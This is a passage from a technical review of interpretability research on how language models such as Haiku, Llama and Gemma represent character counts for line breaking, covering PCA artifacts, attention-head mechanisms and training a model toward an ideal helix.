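The first component alone would distinguish these kernels, and it takes seconds to compute from the mean activations. For the bell-shaped kernel, the comparison is fair only if the activations preserve distances between beliefs, which Shai and colleagues' theory doesn't require.

Ringing is evidence against the simplest version of the theory. With a very long correlation length and only six waves, the predicted cosine similarity to the first count is 0.55 a quarter of the way along the range, −0.30 at the middle, −0.68 at three quarters and −0.54 at the end. It doesn't return above zero, whereas similarities in Haiku become positive again. With a correlation length of 37.5 characters and a five-character error, the predicted similarity to the first count doesn't return above zero either. These figures are for vectors with the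 average subtracted, so the comparison holds only if the measured similarities were also computed that way. If they were, either an exponential kernel is wrong for counts or something else causes the ringing.

The distance at which the rings appear would help identify what else causes them. If training pushes the model to keep all counts distinct but there is room for only six equally strong waves, similarity away from the ends should dip to about −0.3 at a distance of 33 characters and recover to just above zero at 57. Adding dimensions would shorten both distances, but it should not move rings that come from the text. On a curve with dilation, researchers would have to measure these distances separately at low and high counts.

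Finally, researchers could train two small models on the same prose, one with lines of up to 75 characters and the other with lines of up to 150, and compare them over the counts they share. If six waves have to cover the full range of counts, doubling the range should double the width of the central peak and make counts 40 and 50 more similar. If the similarity reflects errors in adding up token lengths, those two counts should be about equally similar in both models. A kernel measured from each set of text would give a separate prediction for each model, and either prediction could be wrong.

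## Open-weight models: the same curve, and a period that matches the window

Sinii and Balagansky looked for the character-count curve in five families of open-weight models and found curves much like Haiku's. T-Tech published their results in February 2026 as a web report, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which is not peer-reviewed. In the stronger models, the curve makes a full turn about every 155 characters. The lines in their test were at most 150 characters wide, so this period might come from the test rather than the models.

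### Which models break lines

Sinii and Balagansky used web documents that had no newlines of their own and were long enough to fill at least ten lines. Wherever wrapping had inserted a newline, they checked whether the model's most likely next token contained one.

| Models | Newlines predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, four sizes | 12.3% to 19.7% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% |
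| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and larger | 60.7% to 67.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 63.9% to 75.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 71.1% to 78.1% |

The score covers only the places where a newline belongs, so a model that broke lines too often would lose nothing.

GPT-2-XL has about 1.5 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as Pythia-410m, but it gets only 19.7% of the newlines right, compared with 63.8% for Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky conclude that training text probably matters more than size. This is plausible because GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the Pythia models learned from the Pile, which also contains source code, emails and court opinions, where fixed line widths are common. The 70-million-parameter model in which Michaud and colleagues found a newline skill is also a Pythia model, about a twentieth the size of GPT-2-XL.

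This natural experiment has several confounds, though. GPT-2 and Pythia split text into tokens differently, which could make characters easier or harder to count. They also represent position differently. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, while Pythia rotates the vectors that attention heads compare, and this difference could affect how easily a head finds the last newline.

The two smaller Pythia models share their training text and most of their design, and accuracy rises with size, from 36.1% to 63.8%. But a linear probe reads the count slightly less well from the larger model (an R² of 0.724, against 0.744). The larger model seems to use the count better without representing it more accurately.

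A cleaner experiment would train the same small model twice on the same documents, with the lines wrapped in only one run. If the curve appeared only in the model trained on wrapped text, the tokenizer and the architecture would be ruled out as sufficient causes. The result still wouldn't explain the ripples, because wrapped text contains regularities in line length and training on it also rewards counting.

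### Three components instead of six

In each of seven models, Sinii and Balagansky trained a linear probe at every layer and ran PCA on the mean activations at the layer where the probe did best. The typical errors in this table are calculated from R² and a standard deviation of 43 characters, as they were for Haiku.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Typical error (characters) | Variance in three components |
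|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 16 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 17 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 20 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 22 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 23 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 31 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 35 | 78.8% |

All of these models represent the count less precisely than Haiku, whose typical error is about five characters. Todd and colleagues get a somewhat higher R² of 0.86 for Llama, also at layer 5, but they left out counts below 20 when they trained the probe.

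Haiku needs six components to explain 95% of the variance, while all the open models except GPT-2 reach 94% to 98% with three. The open models' curves could be simpler, but larger counting errors could also produce this difference, because averaging over larger errors flattens the tight bends more. For the exponential kernel from the previous section, with a correlation length of 37.5 characters, three components explain 79% of the variance among the averages if the counting error is 5 characters, and 97% if it is 16.

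Except for GPT-2, the models in the table roughly fit this explanation. Among the other models, the more accurate the probe, the more variance lies beyond the third component, with only Pythia-160m out of order. The ripples may therefore exist in the open models' individual activations and disappear from the averages. This evidence is weak, because a linear probe also makes errors that have nothing to do with miscounting. GPT-2 has the least accurate probe and the most variance beyond the third component, perhaps because its averages mostly reflect something other than the count.

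### Where the 155 comes from

Sinii and Balagansky measured the period by projecting the mean activations onto the first two principal components, computing each point's angle, and fitting a straight line to the angles as the character count rose. The slope gives the number of characters in a full turn: 154.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B, 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B and 177.1 for GPT-2. (They label these periods in tokens, but their position index counts characters.) They note that the period of the stronger models matches the length of the wrapped lines. They also describe the direction of rotation as a difference between models, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and flipping one component reverses the direction.

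A period so close to the line width is suspicious because PCA tends to produce waves that fit whatever range of data it is applied to. Diaconis and colleagues show how this happens in their model of the US House of Representatives. Legislators are evenly spaced along a line from left to right, and each bill divides the line at a random point. Two legislators disagree exactly when that point falls between them, so the share of votes on which they disagree equals their distance *d*. The standard method recovers a straight line from these distances. But if the dissimilarity is 1 − exp(−*d*), which levels off for legislators who are far apart, the same method bends the line into a horseshoe. The levelling off causes the bend, even though the legislators' politics still has only one dimension.

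The effect appears even in random walks. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein prove that component *k* of a long walk with *n* steps is proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*), where *t* is the step number. The first component is half a cycle, the second is a full cycle, and each later one adds another half. Because the formula depends on *t*/*n*, the waves always fit the length of the walk, so a walk of 300 steps gives the same curves as one of 75, stretched to four times the length. They simulated 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions and got almost exactly these curves.

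Each mean activation comes from a different set of tokens, so errors don't build up from one count to the next as steps do in a random walk, and the smooth path must come from the model's representation of the count. But smoothness is enough to produce waves. Dyer and Kording, discussing Shinn's work on such "phantom oscillations", warn that very different datasets can have similar principal components.

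Two of these waves plotted against each other can look like a circle. Suppose the first coordinate is cos(π*t*) and the second is *r* cos(2π*t*), with *t* running from 0 to 1. The angle changes by 233° if *r* is ½, as in a random walk, and by 270° if *r* is 1. It changes faster in the middle than at the ends, so a straight line fitted to the angle is steeper than one with the same total change. The fitted period is 1.23 times the length of the range for *r* = ½ and 1.13 times for *r* = 1.

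To compare this with the models, we need the number of counts in the range, which was probably 131 rather than 150. Sinii and Balagansky report that the angle moves in its main direction on 99.2% of steps for Llama, 97.7% for Qwen, 80.0% for Gemma and 57.7% for GPT-2. Among numbers of steps up to 149, only 130 can produce all four percentages, and 130 steps means 131 counts. The range may have been 20 to 150, which Todd and colleagues used to train their Llama probe.

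For each model, the average step gives the total turn over 130 steps. The total turn determines *r*, which in turn predicts the fitted period. These predictions are new calculations, not published results:

| Model | Average step | Total turn | Period predicted from two half-waves | Fitted period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94° | 252° | 153 | 154.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.90° | 247° | 155 | 154.2 |
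| Gemma-2-9B | 1.76° | 229° | 161 | 155.1 |
| GPT-2 | 1.82° | 237° | 158 | 177.1 |

For Llama and Qwen, the predictions are within two characters of the fitted periods. A true circle with a period of 155 fits less well, because it would turn about 310° over the same 131 counts, or 2.4° per step, well above any of the measured averages. The predictions are worse for Gemma and GPT-2, whose angles often move backwards, so the first and last angles are a poor measure of the total turn.

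The period of 155 is therefore probably weak evidence about the models. Two half-waves over 131 counts give roughly this period, and its closeness to 150 is partly a coincidence. This calculation assumes that Sinii and Balagansky ran PCA on the same 131 counts, which they don't specify in their report.

A straight-line fit to the angles is also weak evidence of a circle. The line explains 98.3% of the variance in Llama's angles, but it would explain 98.8% for two half-waves with the same total turn. It explains 89.4% even for GPT-2, which predicts few of the newlines.

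### Changing the window

A direct test would be to repeat the measurement with lines of 75 and 300 characters. If PCA fits the waves to the range, the period should be about 1.18 times the range, as it is for Llama with 131 counts. If the circle is part of the model's own representation, the period should stay at 155 characters.

| Range of counts | Period if the waves fit the range | Period measured on a true circle of 155 |
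|---|---|---|
| 75 | 88 | about 94 |
| 300 | 353 | 155 |

The 75-character test can't distinguish the two. Over 75 counts, a circle with a period of 155 covers only about half a turn, but PCA measures angles from the average of that arc instead of the circle's centre, so the points appear to turn through about 245°. The 300-character test is much more informative because a true circle would go round almost twice. The count may also run along a separate straight axis, which gets longer as the range grows and could become the first component, so researchers should also look for rotation in other pairs of components.

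Todd and colleagues come closest to running this test. They fitted a helix with a period of 155 to Llama's activations for lines of up to 150 characters, as the target for a later training experiment. Over counts 20 to 150, the helix captures 69% of the variance in the unmodified model. When they extended the range to 300 and kept measuring in the same directions, the figure fell to 18%, because the curve doesn't make a second turn in those directions.

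This is evidence against a circle that keeps turning, on which count 200 would lie directly above count 45. But Todd and colleagues didn't run PCA again on the longer range, so high counts could rotate in directions the original fit missed. Llama also breaks long lines less accurately, and its representation of counts above 150 may be poor.

The variances over the longer range would also show whether the model's similarities have a length scale of their own, which a theory based on text statistics would have to predict. The period can't show this because it would scale with the range either way. If similarity between counts fades over a fixed number of characters, a longer range contains more distinct counts and needs more components. For an exponential kernel with a correlation length of 37.5 characters, ignoring counting errors, the first three components hold 66% of the variance over 150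 counts and 51% over 300. For a random walk, they hold 83% over any range.

### What the artifact objection leaves standing

PCA creates the waves, but not everything researchers have found. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on the properties of atomic nuclei, gives a way to check. In phantom oscillations, each component has a single frequency, and lower frequencies have more variance. In the nuclear networks, the representations of proton numbers also separate even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness can't explain this separation, because it places neighbouring numbers apart.

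For character counts, the closest equivalent is the ringing that Gurnee and colleagues found in Haiku's cosine similarities, which don't depend on PCA. This ringing is better evidence than the waves are that Haiku's curve has a particular shape, because a curve can ripple without ringing, as the exponential kernel shows. However, it doesn't identify the cause. Sinii and Balagansky published PCA plots for the open models but no table of similarities, which could be computed from the mean activations without new measurements.

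Llama may also depart from the half-wave pattern in its third component. On a path of half-waves, this component should go through one and a half cycles. Todd and colleagues instead describe two components that rotate and a third that rises almost steadily with the count, which is closer to a real helix. Their description can only be approximate, because principal components are always uncorrelated, while a straight line and a sine wave over a full turn have a correlation of 0.78 in absolute value. A plot of each component against the count would show what the third one does.

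The dictionary features don't depend on PCA either. Sinii and Balagansky found features in Llama and Gemma-2-9B that, like those in Haiku, respond most strongly at one count and more weakly above and below it. One in Llama peaks near 62 and one in Gemma near 69, and the peaks of the top 20 features in each model cover almost the whole range. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often didn't mention that they track position. Many separate directions therefore respond to the count, but smooth, overlapping responses like these would also produce waves in PCA.

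When Todd and colleagues removed the top three principal components of the activations at layer 5 of Llama, the average line-breaking error at a width of 150 rose from 7.6 characters to 22.5. Removing three random directions had almost no effect. This is the most direct evidence that the model uses something in the PCA subspace, even if the waves inside it are partly an effect of the method.

They also removed the three directions of their fitted helix, which come from probes for the sine, the cosine and the count itself. This had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, so it gives no reason to think that Llama depends on a wave with a period of 155. The helix could still matter, because a probe can recover a quantity from directions that hold only part of the information.

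Evidence from a larger model covers a much shorter range. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts with several random strings of equal length, between 5 and 49 characters. The model predicts roughly where the next string should end. Three attention heads compare the current position with the length of the earlier strings. The model represents both quantities as vectors that lie on curves, and the two vectors are most similar when the position equals the length. Dunefsky and colleagues measured cosine similarity in the space where the heads make the comparison, so neither PCA nor a 150-character window can account for the match.

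## Comparing the count with the line width: does the computation fix the shape?

A model needs the character count only to compare it with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues traced this comparison in Haiku to a few attention heads, and they argue that it requires a curve in several dimensions. If so, the comparison could explain the curve's shape, and text statistics might matter little. The evidence for the mechanism is strong, but many different shapes would allow the same comparison.

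### How a boundary head detects the end of a line

An attention head in a transformer layer moves information between tokens. It multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a *query* and each earlier token's vector by another matrix to get a *key*. The dot product of the query with each key is that key's score. The softmax turns the scores into shares of attention, and the head copies information from each earlier token in proportion to its share.

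Haiku represents the line width on the newline tokens, along a separate curve from the count's. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for the width and compared them with the 150 probes for the count. In the residual stream, each count probe is most similar to the width probe for the same number of characters, but their cosine similarity never exceeds about 0.25, so the two curves lie mostly in different directions.

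Counts and widths line up differently inside a *boundary head*, which activates the features for an approaching line end. After the head's query matrix acts on the count probes and its key matrix acts on the width probes, each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a similarity close to 1. The head therefore attends to the newline when the count is just below the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost none of this alignment.

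The made-up curve with two waves, one repeating every 300 characters and the other every 100, shows how a matrix can do this. Suppose the two waves are equally strong and the head should respond most when five characters remain. Its query matrix turns the slow wave by 6° and the fast wave by 18°, which moves every count to where the count five higher used to be. For a line width of 60, the scores are:

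| Count | Characters remaining | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | −0.18 |
| 35 | 25 | 0.61 |
| 45 | 15 | 0.89 |
| 55 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.97 |

The same two rotations work for a width of 120, because moving five characters along the curve turns each wave by a fixed angle, wherever the move starts.

### Several heads with different offsets

A head whose response peaks can't tell the two sides of the peak apart. One boundary head in Haiku, for example, has similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku combines several heads with different offsets, usually about three in a layer. They plotted three and noted where each head's output changes most:

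| Head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

Each head's output moves back and forth almost along a straight line. The sum of the heads' outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, with the numbers of characters remaining evenly spaced along it. Those two dimensions account for 92% of the variance. Deleting them raises the loss much more when the next token is a newline than when it is any other token, and substituting a different number of characters remaining changes whether Haiku breaks the line before "aluminum".

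After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that one head alone couldn't give the output its curvature, and correctly predicted that there would be others. Reasoning from the computation to the shape worked here. But the prediction was about the curve for characters remaining, which these heads produce, not the character-count curve, which they take as input.

### What a single number could do

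Gurnee and colleagues argue that a one-dimensional count wouldn't be enough for the comparison, because the dot product of two single numbers is just their product. Even if the head first scales and shifts the count and the width, no choice of constants makes the product cross a threshold three characters before the end of every line.

The argument fails if the vectors also contain a constant, which they do if all tokens share some component. For a count *i* and a width *k*, the query can then be (*i*, 1) and the key (1, −*k*), and their dot product is *i* − *k*. This score is −3 whenever three characters remain, whatever the width. If the other tokens have a fixed score, the softmax makes the newline's share of attention rise from near zero to near one around a chosen value of *i* − *k*. Several heads with different thresholds could estimate the characters remaining.

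Adding *i*² as a third coordinate would even produce a peak. The expression −(*i* − *k* + 5)² is highest when five characters remain. It expands into a dot product of (*i*², *i*, 1) with three numbers that depend only on the line width *k*.

These codes compare the count with the width without any ripples, but they are imprecise, because rescaling the vectors leaves neighbouring counts on a straight line only about a degree apart. The comparison takes two or three coordinates, and the other bends help to keep 150 counts distinct. The computational explanation therefore relies on the shortage of dimensions to account for most of the bends.

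### Sliding the curve along itself

Using several offsets constrains the curve more than using one. Suppose one head aligns count 37 with width 40, and another aligns count 37 with width 45 and count 32 with width 40. Applying the first head's map and then undoing the second's takes count 37 to count 32. If the maps can be undone and the heads keep their offsets at all widths, a single matrix shifts the whole curve back by five characters.

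The loops from the force simulation generally have no such matrix, but curves built from Fourier modes do, including the one for the 12-point clock. Gurnee and colleagues prove this by starting with 150 dimensions, where shifting every vector's entries by one place turns each count's vector into the next count's. The shift leaves the circulant table of similarities unchanged, so it still works after they keep only the top eigenvectors.

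A theory of animal navigation runs the argument in the other direction. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, study grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at any of a set of places arranged in a hexagonal pattern. They require every movement Δ*x* to have a matrix *T*(Δ*x*) that updates the representation *g* correctly from any starting position:

*g*(*x* + Δ*x*) = *T*(Δ*x*) *g*(*x*)

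They show that, for positions on a circle, sliding is enough to force *g* to be a constant plus sines and cosines that complete a whole number of cycles.

However, the requirement doesn't determine which waves appear or how strong they are. A circle with one frequency meets it, and so do random mixtures of waves. To derive grid cells, Dorrell and colleagues also require firing rates to be bounded and never negative, and the code to separate positions well. Similarly, something besides sliding has to explain why Haiku uses several waves for the character count and why they have their particular sizes.

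Sliding also doesn't favour a computational origin over a statistical one. The proof for the Fourier construction begins with a table in which similarity depends only on distance, and it doesn't involve attention heads. If text statistics gave the counts such a table, the curve would slide even if no head ever used it. Karkada and colleagues cite line breaking as a case in which a model uses the geometry of its representations, which fits their view that statistics produce the shape. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) makes a similar point about token positions. It assumes position vectors made of waves, which a head then uses to look a fixed number of tokens away by rotation.

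The two ends of a line might seem to separate the accounts. An exact rotation needs a sine and a cosine of each frequency, whereas the formulas that Karkada and colleagues derived for years give single waves of different frequencies. But over a limited range, a mixture of the other waves can stand in for most of a missing one. New calculations for six half-waves over 150 counts show how little difference this makes:

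| Relative strength of the waves | Change from a five-character shift | Error of the best linear map |
|---|---|---|
| As in a random walk | 4.4% of the variance | 0.3% |
| All equal | 16% | 2.5% |

A curve with two ends can therefore slide well enough for practical use, though less accurately if its fast waves are strong.

The good Fourier fit in Haiku also does not establish that its waves come in pairs. For an exponential kernel with a correlation length of 37.5 characters, one full-cycle sine and cosine explain 51% of the variance, and the top two principal components explain 55%. This gap is well within the 10% that Gurnee and colleagues measured, even though the waves in this example are unpaired.

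### How the heads build the curve

Other heads, in Haiku's first two layers, produce the count. Gurnee and colleagues report that attention heads affect it about four times as much as the MLP layers do. For the first few tokens of a line, a layer 0 head attends only to the previous newline, then it spreads its attention over recent tokens. The share of its attention on the newline therefore roughly measures the line's length so far.

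One of these heads attends to the newline for about four tokens, during which it writes a count of roughly 5 to 20. Once it no longer attends to the newline, it writes a count of about 40, because about eight tokens of five characters each have gone by. It then lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long. In between, it blends the two outputs, so its average output moves nearly along a straight ray.

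Adding such rays makes a curve if different heads respond over different ranges. Suppose three made-up heads write in perpendicular directions, and each goes from 0 to 1 over its own third of the line:

| Count | Sum of the three heads | Squared distance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 50 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 100 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| 150 | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

At these points, squared distance is proportional to the difference in count, as it is on average for a random walk. With many such heads, PCA would therefore find the half-waves of a random walk, although the construction uses no table of similarities between counts. This is another way to get waves without text statistics, but it doesn't explain ringing, because the similarity to the first count on such a path falls below zero and stays there.

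Heads in layer 1 take both the layer 0 estimate and the token lengths as input. Their outputs are already curved because their inputs are, and summing the outputs bends and sharpens the curve further. The five key heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across both layers reach 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the counting by diverting these heads' attention. In git diffs, which list changes to code, the string "@@" marks a place where a model might restart its count. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to this string. Inserting it into the aluminum prompt disrupted the newline prediction, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect, and those with a strong effect mostly looked like code or delimiters. The count thus depends partly on cues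 Haiku learned from particular kinds of text, but these cues affect where counting starts and don't explain the curve's shape.

### A countdown that works in several units

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses a similar comparison for tasks that don't involve line breaks. Dunefsky and colleagues began with prompts such as a request for a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". To find where the model stores the target length, they replaced activations with those from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence. The length information moves to the "-word" token around layer 4, and the model last uses it there at layer 18.

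Three heads at layer 18, which Dunefsky and colleagues call countdown heads, read that token. One responds relatively early in the sentence, one in the middle and one right at the end, and their combined output is strongest just before the target length.

The same three heads compare position with length in prompts that contain random base64 strings (data written as letters, digits and a few symbols) and don't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues took prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the activations at the marks that close the first two strings with activations from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then ended the third string at about the shorter length.

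The position and length curves, which come from the heads' queries and keys, don't line up the same way in all three heads. In two, the best match is roughly where position equals length, but the third matches early positions with longer targets. The similarities also ring, as in Haiku.

Dunefsky and colleagues then compared the keys for base64 strings, DNA sequences and sentences of a stated number of words. For any two tasks, the lengths whose keys match best are nearly proportional (r² between 0.93 and 0.97). This is the best evidence that computation influences the shape. A kernel measured from line-wrapped prose does not explain why a length in words would share a curve with a length in characters, but a head can compare both with the current position only if they are in the same format.

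The evidence is incomplete, though, because the head produces the keys by applying its own matrix to the residual stream. The lengths could have different shapes in the residual stream and become alike only after this transformation.

Dunefsky and colleagues looked for other uses by building probes from the heads' outputs on the sentence task and running them on 10,000 text samples and 5,000 chat conversations. The probes responded near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and cells in text tables. These examples were picked by hand, so they show how varied the uses are but not how common.

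### Other counted quantities

Haiku's representations of row and column numbers in tables also have the baseball-seam shape and the ringing. Gurnee and colleagues didn't trace how the model uses them. A head that looks for another cell in the same column needs an exact match and no offset, so the ringing may occur even where the model doesn't need to shift the code. The helix of token positions in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* is a clearer case of a code that needs to be shifted, so that the model can look back a fixed number of tokens.

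The number of characters remaining, by contrast, lies on a curve with only moderate bends in Haiku's late layers, in a subspace nearly at right angles to the one for the next token's length. The model only has to compute whether that length exceeds the space left, and a plane can separate the two outcomes. On real text, 91% of the time, such a plane ranks a random position that needs a newline above a random one that doesn't.

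Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this curve can be flatter because it covers a smaller range, 1 to 15 in their plots. That can't be the only reason, because the average embedding vectors for tokens of 1 to 14 characters cover almost the same range but form a circle with an additional oscillation. The difference may come from the computation, since subtracting one number from another and applying a threshold doesn't require the curve to bend. It may also come from the averaging, since short tokens differ from long ones in much more than length.

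Token length is also a good test of the statistical theory, because tokens, unlike character counts, have rows in a co-occurrence table. Averaging the rows for tokens of each length would give a predicted curve to compare with the embedding vectors.

### Where the accounts make different predictions

Much of what researchers have measured fits both accounts:

| Observation | Text statistics | Comparison with the width |
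|---|---|---|
| The coordinates are waves | Predicted if similarity depends only on distance | Predicted if heads must slide the curve |
| The curve slides along itself | Predicted, approximately for a range with two ends | Needed for several offsets |
| The waves have particular sizes | Predicted from a measured kernel | Not predicted |
| Tuning widens with the count | Not predicted by the symmetric version | Not predicted |
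| Words and characters share a format | Not predicted | Predicted |

Dilation is a problem for both. Having three characters left means the same on a short line as on a long one, so a head should keep the same offset at every line width. If the curve instead shifted by a constant amount on a logarithmic axis, a head that matched count 37 with width 40 would match count 139 with width 150, and its offset would grow from 3 characters to 11. Gurnee and colleagues report an average offset for each head. Plotting each head's offset against line width would show whether the matrices compensate for dilation.

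Todd and colleagues improved Llama's line breaking by training its activations towards a helix. This doesn't establish where the shape comes from, since a model could also benefit from a shape it first learned from text statistics.

Research on grid cells faces a similar choice between explanations. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reviews models based on how an animal tracks its own movements and models based on eigenvectors of its movement statistics. The eigenvector models produce clean grids only if the animal wanders at random, but real grid cells are more robustly hexagonal. Changing the statistics while keeping the task the same could therefore help distinguish the explanations.

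Researchers could also do the reverse with language models and remove the comparison between count and line width. They could train one small model on prose always wrapped at 80 characters and another on prose wrapped at many widths, then compare the two models' curves over counts up to 80. The first model would never have to read the width from earlier newlines, so it could learn a fixed threshold. If the comparison causes the ripples, the first model's curve should be flatter than the second's. If text statistics cause them, a kernel measured from the 80-character text should predict the first model's curve.

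## Training a model towards an ideal helix

If Llama-3.1-8B breaks lines badly because its character-count curve is untidy, tidying the curve should improve its line breaks. Todd and colleagues tested this, and ran a similar experiment on adding months. They trained the model to place its counts on a perfect helix, without rewarding it for predicting newlines correctly, and its average line-breaking error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But ordinary fine-tuning reduced the error further while barely changing the fit to the helix, and some simpler targets worked almost as well as the helix.

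### The target and the loss

Both kinds of training used *low-rank adapters* (LoRAs), small trainable additions to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Todd and colleagues put them in layers 0 to 5 and trained them on 1,600 web documents, each wrapped at a random width from 20 to 150 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for giving high probability to the actual next token. *Geometric supervision* scores the model only on its activations at layer 5, where a linear probe recovers the count most accurately.

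Three probes, fitted to the original model, turn each activation into a point in three dimensions. The ideal point for count *v* is

*u*ᵥ = (cos(2π*v*/*T*), sin(2π*v*/*T*), *v*/*T*),

which goes round a circle every *T* characters while rising steadily. To choose *T*, Todd and colleagues fitted a line to the angles of the mean activations, as in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, and got 154.8, which they rounded to 155. This period too may therefore come from measuring lines of up to 150 characters. The paper's tests of other training settings don't include other periods.

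Todd and colleagues next aligned the ideal helix with the model's own means using *orthogonal Procrustes*, which finds the rotation or reflection that minimises the total squared distance between two sets of points. For example, if the model's counts go round clockwise and the ideal ones anticlockwise, the method reflects the ideal helix. They then centred the helix on the model's means, made it about 1.2 times as large as the original curve, and kept it fixed during training.

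The loss has two parts:

loss = average of ‖*m*ᵥ − *t*ᵥ‖² / *r*₀² + average of (*σ*ᵥ/*σ*ᵥ⁰ − 0.5)²

Here *m*ᵥ is the mean of the probe outputs at count *v*, *t*ᵥ is its target on the helix, and *r*₀ is the typical distance of the original means from their centre. *σ*ᵥ is the current scatter of individual tokens around their mean, and *σ*ᵥ⁰ is the scatter before training. The second part is lowest when the scatter has halved. For example, if *r*₀ is 2, the mean for count 60 is 1 unit from its target, and the scatter is at 80% of its original value, then count 60 contributes 0.25 to the average in the first part and 0.09 to the average in the second.

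### Fewer large errors

To test the models, Todd and colleagues wrapped 300 documents at widths of up to 300 characters. On each line, they measured how many characters too early the model first predicted a newline.

| Model | Average error (characters) | Fit to the helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| After geometric supervision | 7.3 | 0.93 |

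This measure registers only early breaks, because the test text is already wrapped. A model could lower its error by becoming more reluctant to break lines. But after geometric supervision, the model broke lines early more often than before, though by fewer characters, so reluctance doesn't explain the result. The original model sometimes broke lines 40 to 100 characters too early, and these large errors account for much of its average error.

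Ordinary fine-tuning cut the error by 66% and geometric supervision by 46%, so the geometrically supervised model made larger errors despite having the better helix. Most of the difference comes from passages with one to three earlier lines, where ordinary fine-tuning reduced the error from 32.9 characters to 6.8. In these passages, the model must infer from few lines that the text has a fixed width and what that width is, and training on the newlines of wrapped text teaches this directly. With five or more earlier lines, the two trained models' errors differ by about 0.4 characters, so they may count about equally well despite their different fits to the helix.

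The improvement also extends to lines where the counts no longer follow the helix. Both kinds of training used only lines of up to 150 characters. Over counts from 20 to 300, the fit to the helix rose only from 0.18 in the original model to 0.19 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.34 after geometric supervision. Geometric supervision still lowered the error in 95% of the combinations of line width and number of earlier lines that Todd and colleagues tested, which included widths up to 300 characters.

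Geometric supervision made the model somewhat worse at other tasks. Accuracy fell from 65.4% to 62.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 52.5% to 49.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Ordinary fine-tuning left both nearly unchanged. A likely reason is that the geometric loss does not depend on the model's predictions, so it does nothing to preserve the model's other abilities.

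### Tighter clusters or a better shape?

The rise in fit from 0.69 to 0.93 could come entirely from less scatter relative to the size of the curve, with no change in the curve's shape. Todd and colleagues computed the fit over individual tokens, so scatter around the means lowers it even if the means form a perfect helix. Suppose that scatter accounts for all of the 31% of variance that the helix doesn't explain in the original model. Making the curve 1.2 times as large multiplies the other 69% by 1.44, and halving the scatter divides the 31% by four. The fit would then be 0.99/(0.99 + 0.08), or 0.93.

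Reducing the scatter had only a small effect on line breaking. When Todd and colleagues dropped the second part of the loss, the error was 7.8 characters instead of 7.3. They also tried other targets:

| Target | Where they applied it | Error (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal helix | All three probes | 7.3 |
| The count itself, token by token | Count probe | 7.9 |
| Ideal circle | Sine and cosine probes | 8.2 |
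| Evenly spaced points on a line | Count probe | 8.4 |
| The model's own means, enlarged | All three probes | 9.0 |
| The model's own means, enlarged | Top three principal components | 9.6 |
| Ideal helix | Three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix | Top three principal components | 13.2 |

Training one probe to output the right count gives 90% of the improvement that the helix gives. A straight line of evenly spaced points gives 82%, and enlarging and tightening the model's existing curve without changing its shape gives 73%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training the model to represent the count more clearly, and the shape of the target contributes less.

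The helix's remaining advantage over direct training on the count is 0.6 characters. Results varied by only about 0.1 characters between random seeds, so the difference is probably real. But most of the alternatives used settings that Todd and colleagues chose for the helix. Enlarging the model's own means by more than 1.2 cut the error in the principal-component version from 9.6 to 7.8, which is a bigger change than the helix's lead over a straight line.

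### Removing and transplanting the helix

The principal components are a poor place to put the ideal helix, even though deleting the top three roughly triples the error at a line width of 150. Deleting the top six also raises the error sharply, and in both cases the increase is larger for wider lines. Setting the components to zero has about the same effect as setting them to their average.

Deleting the three helix directions has little effect on the error for lines of up to 150 characters but raises it for wider lines. Todd and colleagues don't explain this difference. The original model may represent short counts in several overlapping ways and long counts in fewer.

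They also *patched* the improved helix into the original model by replacing the three probe outputs at layer 5 with those of a trained model, for every token, and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters with the helix from either trained model.

Training layers 0 to 5 until the probes read the right count could improve the count throughout the residual stream, including in directions that the probes barely use, while patching changes only the probes' readings. This would explain why the helix directions are useful for training even though the model hardly needs them on shorter lines.

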